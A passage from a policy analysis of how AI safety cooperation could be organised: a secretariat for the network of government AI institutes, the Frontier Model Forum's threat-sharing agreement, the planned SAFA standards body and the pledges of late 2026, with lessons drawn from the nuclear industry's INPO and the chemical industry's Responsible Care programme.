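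There is also a good chance that governments will miss the deadline. Chatham House (2026), the London think tank, argues that the political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible for now, because the US and China put national advantage first and middle powers struggle to keep up. It says a crisis may be needed to break the deadlock and advises states and companies to prepare for one. If so, the members should not commit to a permanent host in the next year, because a new framework or a crisis might change what they need. They could prepare by agreeing now on whom the UN should call and what information they would be willing to give it.

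### A small secretariat under a rotating chair

The members can also combine these forms. Of the 148 studies in the 2023 review that looked at a single arrangement, eight dealt with a hybrid, and five of those combined shared governance with a lead organisation. Researchers have hardly examined which levels of trust, size, agreement and skill suit a hybrid, so the case for one here rests more on argument than on evidence.

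Velasco and colleagues recommend a hybrid for the AI summits, a separate series of meetings of political leaders. A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host would remain free to shape the agenda. They warn that moving too fast to a formal secretariat is expensive and reduces flexibility, while a gradual approach lets governments build trust and find out what they need. They also favour a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together to smooth each handover. The summits may need continuity more than the network does, because they are more political and each new host wants to make its mark, but the network could use the same basic design.

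A different member might chair the network each year, with help from the previous and next chairs. Three to five permanent staff would keep the records, arrange meetings, collect comments on drafts and help whichever institute is leading a test. All ten members would still approve the guidance, and the staff would handle no confidential information about unreleased models. The members would then need only a little trust in each other to supervise the staff, who would hold little information worth stealing and make few decisions.

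The main difference from the IAPS proposal is that no member has a permanent seat. Giving the UK and the US permanent seats made sense in 2024, since they had the most developed institutes and were already doing the work. A permanent US seat would now be hard to justify on the country's recent contributions, and keeping the UK while leaving out the US would be an insult. Full rotation avoids having to rank the members.

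Rotation is difficult for some members because they have too few staff to chair the network. Velasco and colleagues describe joint hosting, as when the UK and South Korea organised the Seoul summit together. The network could similarly pair a small institute with a larger one, for instance by having Kenya share the chair with Singapore. Disagreement between the two chairs can stall the network's work, but this is less likely to be serious in a network that mostly discusses testing methods.

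Funding would be a bigger obstacle than design. If five staff cost £150,000 each per year, including office and travel, the total would be £750,000, or £75,000 per member split equally. This is small beside the British institute's budget, but it could be a lot for Kenya. Adan and colleagues suggest voluntary contributions at first and perhaps a formula based on GDP later. A GDP formula would be fairer to small members, but the US and the EU would pay most of the bill, and France could reasonably complain about paying both directly and through the EU. Voluntary contributions would avoid that dispute and let the US stay out without stopping the others, although an office funded by only three or four governments would soon seem to belong to them.

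Starting with seconded staff would be cheaper. Three or four institutes could each lend one person for two years and keep paying that person's salary. But seconded officials still have careers at home and may put their home institutes first, so the office would be closer to a group of lead members than to a separate body.

The members should also put an end date on any secretariat they create. Provan and Kenis argue that a separate body is hard to get rid of once it exists, and a secretariat with little to do will look for more work. If it closed after three years unless the members voted to renew it, they would have to ask whether it had made the joint tests easier to run. It should grow only when they decide to take on work that needs a larger staff, such as a warning system with people on call.

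Before debating a secretariat, the members could take the easier step of publishing who will coordinate the network in 2027, for how long and with what authority.

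## The Frontier Model Forum and other industry forums

The institutes have cooperated for two years without an office, while the leading AI companies, which have far more reason to distrust each other, set one up within months. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and named Chris Meserole its executive director on 25 October, according to the forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its output. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum still had these six members in June 2026.

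### An office that answers to its members

The forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, a category for business leagues rather than charities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The forum focuses on large risks to the public, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members' fees fund the forum. Meserole runs it, and a board of members' representatives oversees its work.

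The Frontier Model Forum is a separate administrative body in Provan and Kenis's sense because it has its own legal identity, does not build AI models, and has a director who works for the network rather than for one company. A board of members that sets strategy is normal for this form.

The companies' control is tighter than they first planned, though, because only they formally supervise the forum. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds to help guide strategy. A 2024 version of the forum's *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board, but the present version does not mention one. Advisers could not have overruled the companies, but they could have objected in public.

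By the end of July 2026 the forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. The institutes' network had published one best-practice document and the reports on its joint tests. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a short brief from one office does not need the approval of ten governments. Still, one would expect a network with staff to publish more.

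The forum had also allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations by June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The forum's news lists awards from the AI Safety Fund, which the trade association SIIA (2024) describes as an independent grant-maker supported by leading AI companies. The fund contributed to the research money that the institutes announced at their San Francisco launch, so the forum and the institutes' network have had a small financial link since that launch.

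### What rivals share and what they keep back

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The forum's staff had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Earlier, they had tried a simpler arrangement, in which the forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic was about to publish on ways round models' safeguards, or OpenAI on people misusing its models.

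The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind those attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with a biological weapon or to act with little human control.

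The Frontier Model Forum also limits what recipients may do with shared information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing safer models, planning for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, internal safety policy, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems.

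Suppose Google's researchers find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Google can share it through the forum, and OpenAI can then test its own models, train them to resist the technique and watch for people trying it. OpenAI could not use the report to advertise the weaknesses of Google's product, since advertising is not one of the nine permitted uses. The limit is harder to enforce in research, because a company may use shared information to train a safer model, and safety work often makes a model more useful as well.

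The forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government body after a specific event, usually because it has to. Incident response is also separate, and the company that had the incident leads it. The 2025 agreement covers only sharing, so it gives the companies a way to warn each other but does not provide for the forum to respond to incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Staff had also used the material to write guidance on requests that could be either legitimate or dangerous. The forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but neither the update nor the forum's May brief describes a particular fix or gives the number of reports. These omissions are understandable because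 the material is sensitive, but they leave outsiders with little to check.

The signatures alone would give a trust density of 15/15, or 1, because every pair among the six has agreed to share. This is misleading because sharing is voluntary, so a company can sign and contribute very little, and because the members may trust the forum's legal protections more than they trust each other. The agreement does not cover model weights, training methods or release plans, where the density is probably close to zero. The members seem to trust each other moderately, and only on security.

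Even so, these rivals exchange more dangerous material than the ten governments do as a group. The institutes' joint work has mostly involved methods that Thurnherr recommends sharing by default, while the companies share working jailbreaks. One reason may be that each company can use a jailbreak report to fix its own model the same day. Another may be that a report reveals little about how to build a better product.

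### What competition law allows

American and European competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. A safety motive helps, but it does not automatically excuse an agreement. When six companies tell each other about a jailbreak, their products become safer without reducing customers' choice. But if they agreed not to release a new model before the summer, they would limit what customers can buy, and a court might treat that as an ordinary restriction of output.

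The companies therefore find it easiest to cooperate on narrow technical matters and hardest on the pace of development. Unlike the forum, a government could change this by requiring a pause or giving the companies legal protection for one.

Many cases between these two are uncertain, and copying by foreign rivals is the best example. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without the owner's permission. The copy gains many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to work together through the forum against such copying by Chinese competitors. A company that learns of a suspicious customer will want to warn the others, but if they all then refuse to serve that customer, the refusal could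 look like a boycott.

Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under competition and export-control law, and said that clarity on distillation would be especially valuable. The members had signed their agreement more than a year earlier, so their lawyers evidently still had doubts. Meserole also asked when the public might gain access to information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

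The forum presumably reduces the legal risk by acting as an intermediary between the companies. Their staff do not need to call each other, in conversations that might turn to prices or release dates, and the list of permitted uses makes the purpose of the exchange clear. A company that led the network could not offer this protection, because it would be collecting its competitors' secrets.

### Six members, and who is missing

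Six members make 15 pairs, a third of the institutes' 45, so size alone gave the companies no reason to set up an office.

The gaps in the Frontier Model Forum's membership are more important. All six members are American. In June 2026, the members did not include Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) or Mistral, the leading French developer. Adding all three would make nine members and 36 pairs of members.

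The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists as criteria a clear ability to develop and deploy frontier AI at scale, a proven commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to the forum's mission. Nationality is not among them. The forum also defines a frontier model broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a Chinese developer less than a year behind the leaders could meet the definition.

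A Chinese company still seems unlikely to join the forum soon. Several members accuse Chinese companies of copying their models, and preventing such copying has become part of the forum's work. Export controls may restrict what American companies can tell foreign ones about their models' abilities. Existing members would also judge whether a newcomer had proven its commitment to safety.

Leaving Chinese developers out does more harm with some dangers than with others. A jailbreak that works on many models, including ones that anybody can download, threatens everyone. The developer of a downloadable model cannot fix copies that people already have, so a warning before its next release would be useful. But a collection of working jailbreaks is itself dangerous, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A sensible first step would be to pass on single warnings without granting membership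 or access to the whole collection.

In February 2026 the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. In May it was also exploring how to share with governments. If eight or ten companies took part, the staff would matter more.

### Where the members' goals meet and part

The members agree most about security. None of them wants criminals to break its safeguards, spies to steal its models or rivals to copy them, and an incident at one company can damage the reputation of all six. Copying also costs them money, so it is hard to separate their concern for safety from their concern for profit.

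They also want common testing methods but are further from having them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that members often have different goals for outside assessments and different approaches to them, and that few outside organisations can carry them out rigorously and securely.

One product of this work is a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which the forum published in autumn 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that companies without a shared method may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on minor ones. The forum has invited comments until 21 December and plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Five members supplied supportive statements. Meta did not, though this may not be significant.

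The members' interests conflict over speed, because each gains by releasing first while the others spend longer on testing. In September 2026, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in favour of managing the pace of development. These were statements by individual companies, and the forum has no rule that would hold members to them.

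The companies also disagree about regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an order to create one. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The forum's office answers to both Meta and Anthropic, so it can hardly take a strong position on such a question. The forum's policy against lobbying keeps it out of the argument, which may be one reason it has held together.

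The companies therefore agree fairly closely on security and test methods but little on speed and regulation, much like the ten governments.

### Work that a rival could not do

Several of the forum's jobs are technically simple, and any of the six companies could do them, but the other five would not trust the result.

- **Handling reports.** A company that reports a weakness in its own model gives the recipient something to use against it. Staff with no product to sell have less reason to misuse the report.
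- **Writing a common scale.** If Microsoft decided how to rate the severity of jailbreaks, its rivals would suspect that the scale made Microsoft's own failures look minor.
- **Setting the terms of exchange.** The forum's legal and technical arrangements have to protect every member's intellectual property equally.
- **Giving grants.** Researchers may find faults in a particular company's models, and they will be more willing to publish them if that company did not choose them for funding.
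- **Speaking to governments.** Meserole could describe the industry's models to Congress in general, while an executive of one company would have spoken, or seemed to speak, for that company.

The need for shared skills is thus high, though for a different reason than for the institutes. The companies have plenty of experts but nobody impartial.

### A second body for rules and audits

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with other developers on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

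SAFA would do things that the forum does not. As 李 describes the plan, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should keep their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some doubted that the American government's testing centre had the resources to do all the testing, but the founders had not settled how to divide the work with it.

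*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the planned authority would have no such supervisor. The three companies wanted a federal supervisor but went ahead without one after the draft order stalled. The White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

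Part of the reason the founders did not give these jobs to the forum is probably that Meta has a seat on its board, and Meta's chief executive had just fought a similar proposal. Three companies that agree can move faster than a divided group of six, but they cover less of the industry. 李 reports that the founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of openly available models in the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Critics fear that the founders will write rules that suit themselves and keep competitors out.

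If SAFA goes ahead, it will probably need an independent appeals panel, which nearly all European networks that enforce rules have. A company whose model failed a SAFA test would have strong reason to distrust a body founded by its competitors. The forum does not need such a panel because it never rules against anyone.

### The pledges of late 2026

Between September and December 2026, forum members also signed several pledges outside the forum.

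*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls.

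According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

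The Accord is a loose network because each company makes the same promises to the government and can keep them without speaking to the others. The closest thing to an administrator is the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which agreed the dates with the companies. It answers to the president, so the companies cannot direct it as they direct the forum.

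Six companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the body that is supposed to accredit them may not exist until 2027. Unless someone supplies a common standard in the meantime, each auditor may check different things, and nobody will be able to compare the results.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. An office is most needed for the alerts, since somebody has to receive them and decide whom to warn, but there is no public sign of one.

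In December several developers agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British and American relations.

Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement on cryptography on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had reported a day earlier that the companies' disclosures had led the National Security Agency to urge an immediate upgrade of cryptographic standards.

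This is close to what the forum's agreement is for, since breaking encryption is plainly a capability of concern in an AI model. But the weaknesses were in other people's software, and the government needed to know about them more urgently than Amazon or Meta did. Two companies with the same discovery could also agree on a statement quickly. For a secret this serious, a narrow arrangement with the government was probably the right choice, regardless of what the forum was told.

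| Arrangement | Forum members taking part | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | All six | Its own staff, under a board of the members |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | A government task force; the companies have no joint office |
| Paris Call | At least Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Apparently no one |
| Dumfries House Principles | At least Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Apparently no one; an outside foundation drafted them |
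| Cryptography statement | Anthropic, OpenAI | The two companies |
| SAFA (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | A chief executive, not yet chosen in September |

Of the six arrangements, only the Frontier Model Forum has a working office that belongs to its members. Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all six, which puts them at the centre of the industry's cooperation. But they compete directly with each other, so neither is an obvious leader for the rest.

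### Can an office press the companies that pay for it?

Critics of the forum argue that its staff cannot force a member to do anything, and risk their budget if they try, because the companies fund the forum and fill its board. If the six members pay equal fees, a single member could withdraw about 17 percent of the income. The forum has not announced any power to penalise members or publish a list of those that ignore its advice. Its sharing agreement is not public either, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

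The forum's advice to governments also tends to suit its members. Meserole promised Congress not to advocate specific policies, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones. In its May brief, the forum warned against defining reportable incidents too broadly and setting deadlines too short for proper analysis. These points are reasonable, and a regulator might well agree with them, but a company hoping for light regulation would also make them. An office with independent board members could more easily show that it had reached them on the merits.

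李 reports a broader doubt from someone who had worked on matters involving the forum. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The list of pledges above gives some support to this view. Stan reports that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised self-regulation of AI in September.

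The forum's best reply is that it was not built to police anyone. In its May brief, the forum argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a commercial disadvantage. On this view, members' control makes candour possible. A company may tell an office it supervises about a weakness that it would describe to a regulator only through its lawyers. The commenter who complained about the secrecy also saw a use for such a channel, since companies might agree to show other laboratories safety research that they would not publish.

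The Frontier Model Forum is well suited to sharing warnings about jailbreaks and threats, because a company that receives a warning already has its own reasons to act on it. It is poorly suited to getting companies to do things they would rather not do, such as delaying a profitable release. Critics are right that the forum cannot make a member do that, and its defenders do not really claim that it can.

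### What the companies can support

The distance measure used for the institutes, in which a lower score means a better fit, gives a similar result. For sharing information about threats and writing common methods, the companies are a small group with moderate trust, moderately high agreement and a high need for neutral shared skills. For binding rules on testing, audits and release, trust is low and agreement is moderately low, while the need for neutral skills remains high.

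| Work | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrative body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats, writing common methods | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Binding rules on testing, audits and release | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The result for sharing is fairly robust. If trust is rated high because of the six signatures, the separate body scores 1.4 and shared governance 2.2, so the order of those two does not change. The forum already has the right form for this work and should keep it. Its most useful reforms would be modest. It could appoint the outside advisers it once promised, publish the agreement or a summary of how members enforce it, and report each year how many warnings the members exchanged.

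The score for binding rules is misleading because the companies' trust is not concentrated in any one member, and a company that set its competitors' release dates would invite a competition case. The separate body ranks next, but if it belonged to the companies, it would have the same weakness as the forum. It could write the rules and train the auditors, but the power to enforce the rules would have to come from a government.

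The companies could now ask the forum's staff, who have already studied outside assessments, to draft a common checklist for the Accord's first audits, with Nvidia and SpaceX joining for that project. SAFA, if it opens, could accredit the auditors, but it should not decide appeals against its own founders or their competitors.

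## What older industry safety bodies show

The Frontier Model Forum, an office that answers to a board of competing companies, is three years old, and nobody has measured whether it makes AI safer. Older industries have longer records. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies both set up joint safety programmes after disasters, and researchers have compared the results with earlier years or with companies that did not join. A third case, from the wood-products industry, did not concern safety but allows a comparison of two very similar bodies.

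### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The utilities that owned America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and by the end of 1980 every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

INPO is a separate administrative body in Provan and Kenis's sense. It runs no reactors, and its members fund it and put their chief executives on its board. INPO describes itself in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. It has a budget of about $110 million and roughly 375 staff, some of them on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. It also has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry, much like the one the forum promised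 in 2023.

INPO teams visit each plant about every two years. A full peer review brings 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other utilities. They watch crews respond to simulated emergencies, examine everything from maintenance to fire protection, and judge the plant by INPO's standards, which are often stricter than federal rules. Between full reviews another team visits, and its size depends on the plant's recent performance.

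INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive at a meeting. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes this feedback as sometimes painful. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives also attend a closed session at INPO's yearly conference where performers are ranked from best to worst. A chief executive can ignore a written report more easily than a poor ranking that peers have seen.

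A bad review also costs money, because the results affect what many utilities pay for insurance. They buy cover from a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have told INPO to give it its reports on them. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators also share the cost if an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all.

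The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants for compliance with the law, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, pushes them to do better than the law requires. The two share data. If INPO learns of a breach that a utility has not reported, it makes sure that the NRC finds out. When a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study mainly of the chemical industry, reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

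INPO had less influence at first. According to slides published by CSIS, some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

### How much credit INPO deserves

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 American nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991. Most began with a scram, in which control rods drop rapidly into the reactor to stop it. A scram at high power strains the equipment, so frequent scrams raise the risk of a serious accident.

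They used a hazard model, which estimates the risk of an unplanned shutdown at each moment *t* after a plant restarts:

risk = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here h<sub>0</sub>(t) is a pattern common to all plants, and *x* covers circumstances such as the length of the previous outage. The number *a* is specific to one plant in one period. If *a* falls by 0.7, the plant's risk roughly halves, because exp(−0.7) is about 0.5.

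The plants ran for an average of 26 days between outages of any kind before the accident, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. In the model, most of the fall in risk came after 1985, and mostly at plants that had been among the worst before the accident. Most of the others did not improve significantly.

One would hope to see this pattern from a body that ranks plants and pressures those at the bottom, and the timing roughly matches INPO's gain in authority. But the NRC was also getting tougher. It inspected plants more closely after 1979, and in the late 1980s its monitoring led to several plants staying shut for years. David and colleagues describe the reforms as led by the NRC. Some of the worst plants may also have been unlucky in the late 1970s and then returned to normal. Nobody can settle this by comparing members with non-members, because every utility had joined.

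INPO's influence is easiest to see in training, since it evaluates the plants' training programmes for accreditation. The number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, much faster than the number of plants. But the NRC was also pressing for better training.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities, the regulator and INPO together, which seems the safer conclusion. INPO probably helped, but there is no evidence that it would have worked without the NRC.

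### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

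The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but let it decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was one reason for the approach, because it limits how far rivals can punish each other. It also constrains the Frontier Model Forum.

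King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work through embarrassment, shared values and good advice alone, or whether polluters would join to improve their reputation and then make little effort. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and type. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. The company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

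Members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The programme had also attracted companies that polluted more than others of their type. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

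The study's models explain little of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also object that the study does not properly account for companies choosing whether to join. They address this by using pressure on a company's other plants. For example, if local politics in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Their published results, which cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, are worse for the programme. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside.

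The same two economists found that membership reduced accidents over those years, but one method put the reduction at 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants and another at 0.66. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010. It suggests that the benefit was limited to the early years or that the rest of the industry caught up.

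It makes sense that a voluntary programme did better on accidents than on pollution, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A company will often follow good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. An AI company likewise has more reason of its own to act on a jailbreak warning than to delay a profitable release.

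### When outsiders began to check

Campaigners had doubted the programme from early on. Li and colleagues describe a test by the Public Interest Research Group, which in 1992 called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. Fifty-eight percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not identify breaches of regulations as an audit would. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

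From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Two studies compared how members' and non-members' results changed after that date. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

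The accident result is weak evidence because accidents are rare. An earlier version of the study had only 150 accidents in 21,741 yearly records, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss. The most likely explanation is that auditors certified a company's management system (its procedures for planning, checking and correcting its work) rather than the amount it emitted. A plant could therefore pass without reducing its pollution.

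The industry's recent figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39 percent since 2017, though hazardous air pollutants fell by only 6 percent. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. But these figures cover only members, so readers cannot tell from them how much the programme contributed.

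Six AI companies have promised audits under the White House Accord. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these audits will change little if the auditors only confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models. The auditors should also try to get round the safeguards themselves.

### Wood products: two bodies, two outcomes

Human and Provan (2000), in *Legitimacy building in the evolution of small-firm multilateral networks*, followed two American networks of wood-products firms. Provan and Kenis use the same two networks to illustrate the tension between internal and external legitimacy. A non-profit body guided each network, but only one of the networks survived.

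Human and Provan distinguish three things that people had to accept before a network was legitimate: the idea that competing firms should cooperate at all, the network as a real organisation with a name and staff, and the dealings between members, which had to seem worthwhile to firms used to working alone.

The surviving network won over its members before it turned to outsiders, and the other network did the reverse. The study measured survival, so it provides no direct evidence about safety.

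Members do not always need an immediate benefit to commit to a network. Komiya et al. (2024) found that firms in one network collaborated because they saw it as right and natural, even though it had low pragmatic legitimacy (the sense that a network serves its members' own interests).

The Frontier Model Forum built its exchange of threat information largely by settling the terms with its members first. SAFA, the planned standards body, is at greater risk of seeking outside approval first, because its three founders have good reason to win over governments quickly. It may later need the cooperation of companies such as Meta that did not help design it.

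### What the AI companies have and lack

A separate administrative body ran each of these efforts, so that form alone cannot explain why their results differed. King and Lenox think INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, they competed less with each other, and the NRC could punish a plant that took advantage of the others. Shared insurance probably helped INPO too. The table compares these conditions with those of the leading AI companies.

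| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Peer reviews and federal inspections | Self-assessment, then certificates from 2005 | Six companies must hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Penalties from the industry body | Pressure from other chief executives, suspension | Expulsion, never used by 2014 | None announced by the forum |
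| Shared costs | Joint liability and a common insurer | Shared reputation | Shared reputation |
| Regulator | The NRC, with close links to INPO | Environmental and workplace regulators | The EU AI Office, but no equivalent in the US |
| Public data on results | Shutdowns | Toxic emissions | Little that outsiders can compare |

Chemical companies already faced government inspections and fines, but having a regulator was not enough. INPO's advantage was a working link with its regulator, which could learn of a member's failure and had the power to close the plant. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

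The AI companies have only part of this system. The EU AI Office has legal powers over them, but the forum has announced no arrangement for telling the office when a member ignores a serious danger. In the United States, no regulator has the NRC's powers over the companies. A link like INPO's to a regulator would also make companies more careful about what they tell the forum, which now depends on their candour. The body that shares warnings should therefore probably stay separate from the one that checks compliance.

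The companies also lack joint liability. They share a reputation, but King and Lenox point out that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think without fixing the problem. A common insurance pool, with premiums that depended on audit results, would give each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety. The pool would be hard to set up because insurers have no long record of AI accidents to price from, and the richest companies might prefer to bear their own losses.

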